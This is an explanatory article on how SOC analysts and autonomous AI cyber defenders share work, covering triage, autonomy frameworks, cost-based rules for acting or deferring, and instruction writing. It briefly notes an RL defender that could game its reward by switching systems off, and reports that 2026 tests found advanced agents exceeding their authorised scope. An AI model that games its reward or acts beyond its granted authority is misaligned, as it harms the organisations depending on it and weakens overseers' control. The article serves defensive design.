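# How security analysts and autonomous cyber defenders work together

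## What autonomous cyber defence is and what analysts do

In autonomous cyber defence, software protects computer networks by choosing and carrying out defensive steps itself, within permissions that an organisation has granted. These steps range from searching records for traces of an intruder to disconnecting an infected computer from the network. People have traditionally done this work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. Analysts are the people in a SOC who investigate alerts and decide how to respond. Vendors sell the software under many names, and "autonomous defender" is a neutral term for it.

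### One alert, from detection to closure

Suppose that one evening a word processor on an accountant's laptop starts a script that contacts an unfamiliar address outside the company. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches what programs do on each computer, matches the sequence to a rule and raises an alert. The alert goes to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, a central store for logs and alerts from across the organisation.

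A Tier 1 analyst picks up the alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: Tier 1 triages alerts, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and does forensic work. Triage means deciding whether an alert is a real attack and how urgent it is. An alert contains little more than the name of a rule, a computer, a time and a severity score, so the analyst searches the logs to find out, for example, where the document came from and whether any other computer has contacted that address. The analyst uses each answer to decide what to search for next.

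Scripted responses handle the part of the work that needs no judgement. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) tools run playbooks, which are lists of steps that an engineer wrote in advance. A playbook might look up an address in a list of known malicious ones, attach the result and open a ticket. It can also isolate a laptop, but it does so whenever its trigger fires and can follow only the branches its writer foresaw, so it is not an autonomous defender.

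The analyst then decides whether the alert looks like an attack. The script may be a macro that the finance department has run every month for years, which would make the alert a false positive, harmless activity flagged as an attack. The analyst then closes it with a note and maybe asks an engineer to adjust the rule. If it looks like an attack, the analyst moves to containment, which means limiting the damage, by isolating the laptop and suspending the account. The case then goes to Tier 2, where someone works out how far the intruder got. It closes once the laptop is clean, the account works again and the record is complete. If the analyst isolates the laptop over a false positive, the accountant may miss the payroll deadline, and if the analyst dismisses a real attack, the intruder can keep working through the night.

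This is hard mostly because so few alerts come from real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. One SOC is too little evidence for a general figure, but any imbalance of that size causes trouble, even for very good software. Suppose one of 10,000 alerts is a real attack, and a classifier is right 99% of the time on both attacks and harmless activity. It will very probably flag the attack, but it will also flag about 100 harmless alerts, so a flagged alert has roughly a 1% chance of being real. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face such a stream for whole shifts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or skimming by severity score, and a careful attacker can hide among the alerts they miss.

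### Detecting and acting

Software has long helped with the early part of this sequence, but much less with the later part. Lohn, Knack and colleagues wrote *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023) for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It separates autonomy for detection (spotting and analysing attacks) from autonomy for action (defending and responding). In the literature they reviewed, detection applications outnumbered response applications five to one.

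Their example of why this matters is HermeticWiper, malware that Russia launched against Ukrainian organisations the night before the invasion of February 2022. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and published signatures to identify it, but it was still disabling computers at least a month into the war.

The ambition to automate both halves has a military origin. In October 2017 a NATO research group held a workshop in Prague on intelligent agents for cyber defence. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports the discussions. The participants imagined partially autonomous agents that patrol a friendly network and react to hostile software far faster than a person could, before it does major damage or destroys the agents. Some of these agents would sit on vehicles or missiles with unreliable communications, where asking a human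 may be impossible. Two of the eight questions the participants set themselves were how an agent would collaborate with people and how to keep it from taking destructive actions nobody wanted.

Six years later there was still no settled definition. Lohn and colleagues wrote that, at minimum, such agents would do some of the work of human defenders, protecting systems and detecting and reacting to malicious activity "at the speed of digital attacks". Definitions differed over how broad the agent's tasks are, where it may operate, how far it may act on its own decisions and what is left for people to do. Their own definition was ambitious in scope but confined the agent to the defended network, with no offensive action outside it. They found no such system in operational use after two literature reviews and 23 interviews with experts in the UK, the US and Australia, and they expected it to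 take years to build one that fully met their definition.

### Two kinds of defender

The agents that Lohn and colleagues had in mind learn by reinforcement learning. An agent tries an action in a simulated network, which researchers call a gym. One program gives the result a numerical score, called the reward, and another adjusts the agent so that it comes to favour high-scoring actions. In the second CAGE challenge, a public competition for such agents, the gym had thirteen computers, 62 possible observations and 158 possible actions, such as cleaning a computer or setting up a decoy. The winning entry considered only 36 of those actions. By comparison, a player in the board game Go has up to 361 legal moves, and a defender of a real network has an effectively endless number of possible actions.

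This method has two weaknesses that matter to the people who would work with it. First, an agent rewarded only for keeping malicious software off all systems can score perfectly by switching the systems off. Second, the agent is hard to transfer to other sets of devices, because the shape of its neural network fixes the devices and actions before training starts. In 2023 it was unclear how to add even a new laptop. The agent also outputs only a choice from a list, and has no built-in way to take an instruction from an analyst or give a reason.

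The second kind of defender is built on a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind chatbots, which learns from vast amounts of text and produces text. Developers make it an agent by placing it in a loop. The model receives an alert and a list of tools, then writes a request, such as a log search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text, and the model writes another request or a verdict. Developers don't have to list every action in advance, and the tools can be the SIEM and EDR systems that the SOC already owns. Lohn and colleagues described the change as a move from AI within cyber tools to "agents that utilize cyber tools".

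An LLM agent investigating the accountant's laptop could run much the same searches as the Tier 1 analyst and write up the result in a paragraph. If it had permission to call the isolation function, it could also contain the laptop. One difference from the older type is that an analyst can tell it in ordinary words that finance runs a macro every month, and ask it why it reached its verdict. Its answer may be fluent and still be wrong.

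### What organisations run now

The 2023 finding is out of date, but it is hard to say by how much because most of the figures come from companies that sell security products.

The highest figure is from Strike48, a security startup that polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US for a report on the second half of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. Either SOCs adopted agents very quickly within a few months or the two polls reached rather different people. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) gives a lower figure from the vendor Dropzone AI, with 39% using AI in full production. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported an even lower figure in October from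 the security company Flashpoint, which found that 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI.

These numbers need not contradict each other, since "deployed", "in full production" and "actively deployed" can mean anything from a trial on one type of alert to a system that handles the whole queue. That makes them almost useless as a measure of autonomy. Strike48's survey, which had the most enthusiastic results, also has more detailed answers that help a little. Only a minority of teams (30%) claimed to give agents high or full autonomy, while 23% let them act within defined boundaries and 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand.

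According to IT Pro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*, another vendor, ExtraHop, found that 68% of threat detections still need manual work to resolve. This is consistent with the other evidence, but the survey's figures are somewhat doubtful. Analysts apparently spend 68% of their day on reactive triage and data gathering and 44% on proactive work, which adds up to 112%.

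Independent evidence is scarcer. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies and found that only a small subset tested anything in a working SOC. They marked vendors' production results separately from peer-reviewed trials with analysts. They conclude that the field has many sophisticated systems but comparatively little proof that they keep working under real conditions.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a UK trial in which teams from nine government organisations used LLMs to look for weaknesses in public government code. One team chained six agents, each of which read and challenged the previous agent's work, and a person then checked every line before escalating anything. Over a month, the participants identified 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model fees. The trial is good evidence that such agents can do useful defensive work in real organisations,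 but it did not test how well an agent would judge a live alert or decide when to isolate a laptop. Cyber Shield, a plan by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for a common framework for AI agents in defence, is still a proposal, according to Teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*.

So LLM agents are at work in a good many SOCs, mostly under close human control, and nobody independent has counted them.

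### How much time an attack leaves

The usual argument for giving software more authority is speed. Lohn and colleagues point out that an agent loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step, and attackers now have agents too.

The best current measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help, and both succeeded in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. Its fastest run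 took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

If an attack began on the accountant's laptop at seven on Tuesday evening, it would finish around half past ten the next morning at the median pace, and soon after midnight at the fastest. An analyst who saw the alert that evening would have time to act, but might not if it sat in the queue until Wednesday morning.

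The test doesn't show much more than that. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than intended. More importantly, the network had automated endpoint protection but no SOC, so no person or AI system was responding to anything. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. The results do suggest that an undisturbed attacker needs a matter of hours.

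This narrows the case for automating defence on grounds of speed. For an attack that takes all night, software may help most by investigating every alert promptly and waking someone up. Software that acts without human approval is easier to justify against something like a wiper, which can destroy a computer before anyone has read the alert. Lohn and colleagues add that large file transfers take time even for a machine and that automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection, both of which leave people some time to respond.

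### Trust, reliance and a changed job

Whether the software helps depends on what analysts do with its output. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would have serious consequences. Reliance is what the person does with the output, and the two can differ. An analyst may tell an interviewer that she distrusts the new agent but still approve everything it proposes at the end of a long shift.

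People can rely on automation too much or too little. Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when the person should have checked or rejected it. Disuse is ignoring, bypassing or switching off automation that would have helped. The distinction comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with automation in fields such as aviation. *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls over-reliance "misuse", but "over-reliance" is clearer in security, where "misuse" usually suggests an attacker or a dishonest employee.

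Over-reliance is hard to notice in a SOC because so few alerts are real. If one alert in 10,000 is real, a program that labelled every alert harmless would be right 99.99% of the time. An analyst who accepted all its labels would see nothing wrong for weeks, until the program missed a real attack. Disuse is even harder to notice. If a team has switched off automatic isolation and an intruder spreads overnight, the incident report will describe the intruder but may well not mention that isolation was off.

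Avoiding both takes work that used to be a small part of the job. When software runs the searches, someone still has to tell it what is normal in the company and what it must never touch, then read its account of the evidence and judge whether the verdict follows. Several of the requirements that Lohn and colleagues drew from their interviews concern this work: people must be able to redirect or stop the system (directability), see what is going on (observability) and review its decisions afterwards (auditability). Staffing seems to have begun to change accordingly, since 42% of respondents to the Strike48 survey were retraining their most junior analysts to supervise agents.

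As software takes over the steps, more of the analyst's work becomes communicating with the software and talking to other people about what it does. On Wednesday morning the accountant will want to know why her laptop is offline, and the analyst will have to explain why the software disconnected it.

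## How authority to act is divided

The software can disconnect the accountant's laptop without asking only if the organisation has given it that authority. With a human in the loop, the software proposes isolating the laptop and does so only after an analyst approves. With a human on the loop, the software isolates the laptop at once, and a supervising analyst can reverse it. Under full autonomy, the software acts without supervision, though someone may read the records later.

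The difference matters most when analysts are busy. If the alert comes at three in the morning while the only analyst on duty is working on something else, the laptop stays connected under the first arrangement and goes offline under the second. Supervision also requires time and a working way to undo actions. An analyst who oversees hundreds of automatic actions an hour can't really intervene in any of them, even with the formal authority to do so.

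### One permission for each action

A defender investigating the laptop may take a dozen different actions in five minutes. Searching the logs changes nothing. Isolating the laptop stops the accountant working for the evening, but one command reverses it. Wiping the disk destroys whatever she hadn't saved elsewhere. If an organisation has one autonomy setting for the whole system, it must either make the software wait for approval to search a log or let it wipe disks without approval. It makes more sense to grant authority separately for each action and each kind of target, since isolating a server that takes payments has more serious consequences than isolating a laptop.

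Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), point out that many organisations already let intrusion prevention systems isolate compromised computers under set conditions, while people still assess what an attack means for the business. They argue that the right degree of autonomy varies between functions and even between phases of the same task. Lohn and colleagues note that human defenders, too, rarely have full autonomy to act without further approval.

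Closing an alert is also an action. *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests responses and leaves the decisions to people. However, its first stage discards every alert it classifies as benign. If that stage misclassifies an attack as benign, the analysts never see the alert or a suggested response.

### Scales, levels and roles

Lohn and colleagues suggested setting autonomy according to the complexity of the action and the impact of an error. Looking up an address would presumably sit at one end of such a scale and rebuilding a company's login system at the other. Impact seems the better guide, since a single command can wipe a disk. They said the right level also depends on the deployment and on how much risk the organisation tolerates. They left open whether an emergency could justify extra autonomy and whether some actions should always need a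 person. They did not test the scale.

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed scheme, adapted from the automation levels used for self-driving cars. Each level has a range of values for autonomy, A, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Level | A | What the software does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|
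| 0 | about 0 | Nothing on its own | Handles every alert and response |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and recommends steps | Makes every decision |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Runs routine steps and prepares responses | Approves critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Carries out defined tasks, such as isolating computers | Supervises and handles exceptions |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Handles whole incidents, including recovery | Audits decisions and sets policy |

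By the definitions above, a human is in the loop for critical actions at Level 2 and on the loop at Level 3. Mohsin and colleagues use the terms less consistently, putting "Human-in-the-Loop" in the title of Level 3 and elsewhere calling Level 2 typical of on-the-loop work. When comparing products, it is therefore more useful to know which actions the software can take without human approval than which level is on the label.

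The value of A comes from a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Human involvement, H, is whatever remains: H = 1 − A. Trust has its own formula:

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

E is the system's explainability, P its past performance and U its uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1. So T is a score for the system and does not measure an analyst's trust in it.

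The formulas give odd results with actual numbers. Shutting down a payment server might have a low complexity of 0.2 and the maximum risk of 1. With both weights at 0.5, a T of 0.6 gives an A of 0.76, which is Level 3, so the software could shut the server down without being asked. A T of 0.9 gives an A of 0.94, which is Level 4. At T = 1, risk drops out of the formula and every action gets full autonomy. The trust score has a similar problem. With equal weights, a system that explains itself perfectly and is never uncertain scores 0.8 even if its past performance is only 0.4, so a fluent, overconfident language model could score rather well.

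Mohsin and colleagues also promise trust thresholds for each task, but they give them only as "high", "medium" and "low". Blocking a known malicious address requires high trust and has an A of 0.8 to 1. Sorting phishing emails with human review requires medium trust and has an A of 0.4 to 0.7. Investigating an attack through a previously unknown flaw is rated low on trust, with an A of 0.1 to 0.3. The ordering is sensible, but they don't say how good a system's record must be before a SOC moves it up a level.

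### What the CyberAlly exercises tested

The evidence for the five-level framework comes from wargames in which four attackers faced ten defenders on a simulated port. The attackers targeted depth sensors in the shipping channel, a conveyor belt for iron ore and a driverless train. The defenders used a version of CyberAlly built on OpenAI's GPT models. They first checked all its output and later let it handle routine work under supervision.

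Mohsin and colleagues report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, the time to investigate an incident fell from three hours to one, and the mean time to respond fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. But they describe no control group that faced the same attacks without CyberAlly, and they don't explain where the "before" figures come from. Defenders may well get faster with practice, and the attacks changed from one exercise to the next. The team also didn't vary the autonomy level while keeping everything else the same, so even a real improvement would be weak evidence that the levels caused it.

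Analysts sometimes had to reverse unintended blocks made by CyberAlly. The paper doesn't report the number of these blocks or the consequences of each, information that would help a SOC decide which actions to delegate.

Kim and colleagues collected more than 60,000 alert messages in a two-day exercise and measured only how well the first stage sorted them. They repeatedly trained that stage on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest. They did not compare teams with and without the assistant.

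### Four roles and a new job

Yaich and colleagues sort agents by role. An Assistant recommends and summarises but never acts. An Auto-Pilot carries out predefined actions in stable conditions, usually on large volumes of unimportant alerts. A Companion works through cases that need interpretation with the analyst. An Operator decides and acts within set limits, for example to contain an attack in progress. The roles correspond to rising but overlapping levels of autonomy.

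They arrived at these roles by listing 29 functions of a SOC and asking how much deliberate thought and attention each one needs and how many people must coordinate on it. Very few functions were quick, undemanding and suited to one person, which are the best conditions for automation. Choosing a remedy for an attack, by contrast, takes slow thought from several people.

Yaich and colleagues' most useful suggestion is probably a thirtieth function, "Agent Collaboration and Oversight". Tier 1 analysts would approve or reject proposed triage and containment, Tier 2 would adjust response strategies together with the agents, and Tier 3 would decide which agents exist and what limits they have. Listing supervision as a function lets a manager assign people and hours to it, so analysts don't have to fit it in between alerts. The proposal is still only a design, with prototypes and trials in working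 SOCs left to future work.

### When acting alone costs less than asking

None of these schemes determines whether the software should isolate a particular laptop now or wait for an analyst. A simple comparison of costs comes closer to doing so. Let p be the chance that the alert is a real attack, D the loss from waiting for a person while a real attack continues, and F the cost of acting against something harmless. F includes lost work and sales, and perhaps legal claims.

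If the software acts alone, it does needless damage only when the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it waits and the analyst then decides correctly, the delay does harm only when the attack is real, so the expected cost is pD. Acting alone is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pD, which rearranges to:

p > F/(F + D)

The cost of isolating a laptop that really is infected doesn't appear, because the analyst would isolate it too.

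Two invented cases show how much the threshold can vary. Suppose wrongly isolating the laptop costs £200 and waiting during a real attack costs £5,000. The threshold is then 200/5,200, or about 3.8%. If wrongly shutting down a payment server costs £100,000 and waiting during a real attack costs £50,000, the threshold is about 67%. At an estimated 10% chance of attack, the software should isolate the laptop, because isolation costs £180 on average and waiting costs £500. It should ask an analyst before shutting down the server, because a shutdown costs £90,000 on average and waiting costs £5,000.

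Although the 3.8% threshold for isolating a laptop is low, many alerts fall below it. A flag from the 99% accurate classifier in the earlier example means only about a 1% chance of an attack, so isolating every flagged laptop would cost £198 per flag, against £50 for waiting. The software has to investigate first and find evidence that raises p above the threshold. A SOC must estimate p from how similar alerts turned out in the past.

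**When the analyst also makes mistakes.** The rule assumed a perfect analyst. Suppose instead that she approves a fraction w of the proposals against harmless activity and dismisses a fraction m of the real attacks, and that an attack she dismisses costs L in total. The threshold becomes:

p > (1 − w)F / [(1 − w)F + (1 − m)D + mL]

If she wrongly approves 20% of the harmless cases and misses 10% of the real attacks, and a missed attack on the payment server costs £500,000, the threshold falls from 67% to 46%. Both kinds of error lower the threshold because they make asking her less useful.

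If the analyst approves everything, asking her adds delay without catching any errors, so the threshold for acting without asking drops to zero. That doesn't mean the software should act on every alert, since ignoring a weak one may be better than acting or asking. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece of May 2026, calls a disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability". Yaich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which a person and a program together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

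The software needs stronger evidence before it takes an action that is hard to reverse. The £200 cost of disconnecting the laptop assumes that someone reconnects it the next morning. If the help desk takes two days and the cost rises to £2,000, the threshold rises to 29%. If the software wants to wipe the laptop and a wrongful wipe would destroy £8,000 worth of work, the threshold is 62%. The alert and the laptop are the same in each case, which is another reason to grant authority by action. An analyst may also learn an hour after the wipe that the script was the finance department's usual macro, too late to undo the damage.

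The software can often choose a milder action. Blocking the payment server's connections to unfamiliar addresses might cost £2,000 if the alert is false and prevent £30,000 of the £50,000 loss if it is real. Blocking them without an analyst's approval is therefore worthwhile once the chance that the alert is real reaches about 6%, and the software can let an analyst decide whether to shut the server down.

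The rule treats each alert separately, but many mistakes can happen at once. A faulty update could make every laptop in the company look infected, and isolating a thousand laptops costs much more than a thousand times £200 if the whole company stops work. An attacker could also fake signs of an intrusion. Lohn and colleagues warn that skilful attackers can manipulate an AI system's inputs to make it take the wrong decisions they want. Limiting how many computers the software may isolate in an hour would reduce both risks.

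### How software decides when to ask

The cost rule needs an estimate of p, and software can produce a very confident estimate for a kind of attack it has never seen. Machine learning researchers have two related remedies. In rejection learning, a model learns to give no answer when the risk of error is high. In learning to defer, it passes such cases to a person.

*A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) applied both ideas to security. An alert first goes to a program called the rejector, which scores how closely it resembles the attacks used to train a second program, the classifier. If the score is above a threshold, the classifier identifies the attack. Otherwise the alert goes to a human expert, with the reason for the deferral and the classifier's best guess. If the expert is also stuck, she and an AI collaborator investigate the case together.

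They tested the design in simulations without human participants. One simulation used a dataset of network attacks from 1999. The classifier scored 99.5% on the kinds of attack it had learned but only 33.4% on the full set, because it assigned every new kind to a familiar category. Deferring to a simulated expert raised the score to 35.2% at best, and lowered it to 32.8% under one assumption about what the expert knew. Deferral helped so little because only 5,012 of the unfamiliar records were of kinds the expert could recognise, while 107,474 were of kinds that neither the expert nor the classifier knew.

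The collaboration stage then raised the score to 96.2%, but only because Tariq and colleagues assumed that the expert and the collaborator would resolve every remaining case. When they assumed that half would be resolved, the score was 65.7%. They also had GPT-4 play both the analysts and the collaborator on seven unfamiliar attacks, with half a point for advising caution. The best pairs scored six out of seven. This is a reasonable check that the parts work together, but it provides little evidence about human analysts.

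The rejector also checks only whether an alert is familiar. It would pass a well-known attack on the payment server to the classifier, even though a mistake there could cost £100,000. Ndichu and colleagues mention a later proposal that shows analysts calibrated confidence scores and sets thresholds according to the cost of errors, though its evaluation used a benchmark dataset. When scores are calibrated, about 70% of the alerts with a score of 70% are real attacks, so the score can be used as p in the cost rule.

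*REFINE* (2026) describes an agent with narrower authority, which follows written triage instructions and can only suggest dismissing an alert or escalating it to a person. It is meant to be right as often as possible without ever dismissing a real attack, so one missed attack outweighs any number of false alarms left in the analysts' queue. This division of authority is sound, but developers can only use past alerts to check that the agent never dismisses a real attack, and those alerts may include few examples where attacks are very rare.

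The length of the analysts' queue also affects when the software should act alone. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a more general study of language models that consult experts, varies the cost of asking with how busy the experts are. Suppose a backlog means that the laptop alert will wait until the loss from a real attack has grown from £5,000 to £20,000. The threshold falls from 3.8% to 1%, and a flag from the classifier alone is almost enough to justify isolation. The software would then act on its weakest evidence when analysts are too busy to notice its mistakes, so a SOC would do well to set a minimum for p that applies however long the queue is.

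The same study deals with the problem that the system learns only from the cases it sends to people, and only once they have finished. A defender that confidently dismisses one kind of attack may therefore never get the feedback needed to correct the error. A SOC could reduce this risk by having analysts check a random sample of the alerts the software closed by itself.

### How much speed approval gives up

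The main argument against requiring human approval is that waiting for it gives attackers time to act. Computer Weekly's piece argues that security teams should plan for autonomous systems to carry out both attacks and defence, and that the time people take to validate, escalate and decide has become a weakness. Rik Ferguson, a vice-president at the security vendor Forescout, makes a similar argument to EM360Tech, although he also warns that AI "has been engineered for speed, not accuracy". Vendors have a commercial interest in making this argument, though it may still be correct.

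Organisations have held back for understandable reasons. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the security startup Permiso, says that someone who takes down the chief executive's email worries about getting fired. For that person, F includes losing their job, while the company bears most of D. An analyst may therefore wait when the company would prefer her to act.

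If the speed argument is right, D in the rule grows quickly with every minute of waiting. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disputes much of this. MalwareTech accepts that automated attacks are fast, citing the SQL Slammer worm of 2003, which doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds, but argues that people still do most of the work of moving from the first computer to the rest of the network in the targeted ransomware attacks that do companies the most damage.

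In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from a first foothold to another computer or to higher privileges, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike cited by MalwareTech. The fastest case took 27 seconds. The average had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT appeared, so AI is at most part of the explanation. These times are much shorter than the hours the models needed in AISI's December test, but they cover only one step of an attack.

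Waiting up to five minutes for an analyst to answer does little harm when an attacker takes half an hour, but is far too slow when the attacker takes 27 seconds. A language model might also be too slow. MalwareTech estimates that one would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process attack data as long as the blog post. A fixed rule, or a network that never exposes the passwords, is likely to work better against the fastest attacks.

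The post is less convincing on what AI attackers can do because it relies on an earlier AISI test, in which the model Mythos Preview took over an undefended network in three of ten attempts. Newer models succeeded in the December test, so that result is out of date. MalwareTech may still be right that few criminals use such agents.

The post also describes a delay that faster triage can't remove. In many organisations the SOC can declare an incident but has to wait for other departments to agree on the response. If they take 30 minutes, an average attacker has already moved on, even if the software reached its verdict instantly. MalwareTech uses this as an argument against vendors of AI for SOCs, but it is also a reason to decide in advance who may contain what, so that the analyst or the software can act when the alert arrives.

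According to MalwareTech, alerts about programs that steal stored passwords are almost always real, so p is high. Locking the stolen accounts without approval may therefore be worthwhile, unless an important service depends on one of them and F is also high.

People can also keep control without approving each step. Lohn and colleagues suggest that operators could guide and adjust the system throughout an engagement. During an outbreak, for example, an analyst could give the software permission for the next four hours to isolate any laptop that contacts a certain address. The software could then act immediately, without asking her about each laptop.

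### Keeping an agent within its authority

In tests during 2026, agents built on the most advanced models went beyond the scope that their operators had authorised. This is a strong reason to keep permissions narrow and enforce them outside the model. An instruction not to change the payment server protects it only as long as the agent follows that instruction. If the agent's account has no right to change the server, the server will reject the command even when the agent misreads or ignores its instructions.

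Computer Weekly recommends limiting autonomous actions tightly at first and gradually allowing more as confidence grows. The accountant's company could give the agent an account that can read the logs, isolate at most ten office laptops an hour and do nothing else without approval. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions or edit the record of its actions. If it performs well for several months, the company could add another action, such as suspending ordinary user accounts. The limits also help if an intruder takes control of the agent, because the intruder gets only the agent's permissions.

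## How analysts instruct a defender

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but someone still has to tell it what to do about a particular attack. Maymí and Thomson (2018), in *Human-machine teaming and cyberspace*, called for interfaces that let people and software agents communicate and pass tasks to each other, and for security staff who know when to give an agent a task and when to question its reports. How much an analyst can tell an agent depends first on how its developers built it.

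### Rewards and written instructions

A reinforcement-learning agent has no built-in way to take an instruction, so its priorities come mainly from its training reward. Suppose its developers subtract 10 points for every hour an infected computer stays connected and 2 points for every hour a computer is offline. The agent learns to isolate infected computers because it loses fewer points that way. If the accountant's laptop is infected on payroll day, an hour offline might deserve a penalty of 15, but the trained agent will still isolate it. Developers can retrain the agent, or they can make the penalties an input from the start so that operators can adjust them later, though adjustable penalties only cover priorities the developers foresaw. Operators can also have a separate program remove an action from the agent's options, which enforces a ban but doesn't allow for an exception such as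 "unless the backups are in danger".

An analyst can tell a language-model agent in writing that payroll is due at noon. The software around the model can add her message to the model's input between tool calls, so she can change the goal halfway through an investigation. But a written instruction has no guaranteed effect. A reward function gives every outcome a definite value, whereas "be careful with finance" could lead the model to do different things at different times.

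### Turning four words into an instruction

"Contain the infected host" (a host is any computer on a network) is a good enough request from one analyst to another, because the colleague knows what the computer is for and whom to phone. Maymí and Thomson cite interviews with twelve security professionals which found that detecting intrusions depended heavily on local knowledge. Triage teams had to ask local staff about the network's quirks before they could tell whether an intrusion had occurred.

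An agent needs written instructions. A full instruction states the goal, the priorities when goals conflict, the permitted and forbidden actions, the relevant facts about the organisation, when to ask someone, and when the permission expires.

Suppose that at 23:00 the agent reports that the accountant's infected laptop has been connecting to a backup server, where an unfamiliar program has just started. Isolating the server would stop the night's backup. Engineers are also installing an approved update to the backup software, which might explain the program. Company rules require the infrastructure manager's approval before anyone takes the server offline, and she is on a flight. The analyst might write:

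> Stop the intruder spreading from the accountant's laptop or the backup server. Protecting existing backup copies comes first, and finishing tonight's backup second. Isolate the laptop now. On the server, you may read logs and block internet connections, except to the update supplier. Do not shut the server down, wipe it or change any backup copy. Engineers are updating the backup software until 02:00. Treat a program as part of the update only if its file fingerprint matches the approved change record. If an intruder controls the server, ask the infrastructure manager and her deputy, at the same time, for permission to isolate it. If neither answers within five minutes, or if backup copies start to disappear, isolate the server and phone me. This permission ends at 06:00. After that, leave existing blocks in place and take no new action without approval.

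With only the original four words, the agent might isolate the server immediately and interrupt both the backup and the update. Or it might notice the update and dismiss the unfamiliar program as part of it. The update's timing is weak evidence that the program belongs to it, because an intruder can be active at the same time. A file fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, is much better evidence, because a different program will almost certainly have a different code.

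Asking both managers at once saves time. In CrowdStrike's figures for 2025, the average intruder took 29 minutes to get further into a network, and the agent would use up 20 of those if it gave each manager ten minutes in turn. The rule for what the agent does when neither answers is legitimate only if the manager agreed to it beforehand, because otherwise the analyst has given the agent an authority she doesn't have.

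Without the time limit, the agent might use one night's permission to isolate the server three months later over something unrelated. The analyst also has to specify what happens to the existing blocks at 06:00, because an intruder could regain access if those blocks expired with the permission.

### What analysts ask for in practice

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the best record of what analysts type to a language model. It studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks around the clock. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) reports that they were based at centres in Ireland and Canada. They could use the model as they liked, provided they gave it no sensitive or identifying data.

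The largest group of queries, 31%, asked about computer commands, typically what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing (e.g. "make this better"), and 11% were about code, scripts or search patterns. Only about 4% asked whether something was malicious. Queries averaged 25 words, but a few very long ones raised the average, and some analysts consistently wrote fewer than 20 words.

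Most exchanges were short. Singh and colleagues found that 41% of queries were one-offs and the rest formed 532 conversations. Each conversation contained at least two queries, so one-offs made up a larger share of exchanges, about 71% by their counts. About 93% of exchanges had three queries or fewer.

Analysts may have rarely asked GPT-4 for a verdict because it had no access to the internet or to the SOC's systems and saw only what they pasted in. It makes sense to ask such a model what a command does, but much less sense to ask whether the company is under attack. The researchers think analysts prefer evidence and want to keep the decision for themselves. They may also be right, but GPT-4's limited access is a simpler explanation. The model also couldn't isolate a machine, so the study provides little evidence about how analysts would delegate work to an agent that can act.

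This study also covers only one company and one model, which is now old. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, and 34 of the 45 analysts were light users, but the two most common kinds of task were the same with the ten heaviest users excluded. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were correct or whether analysts worked faster.

Even so, if analysts tend to write short queries, a SOC can write down in advance what each server is for, which actions are off limits and whom to call, and have the software add this to the instruction for every case. The analyst then adds only what is new that night, perhaps in 25 words.

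### Handing work over and taking it back

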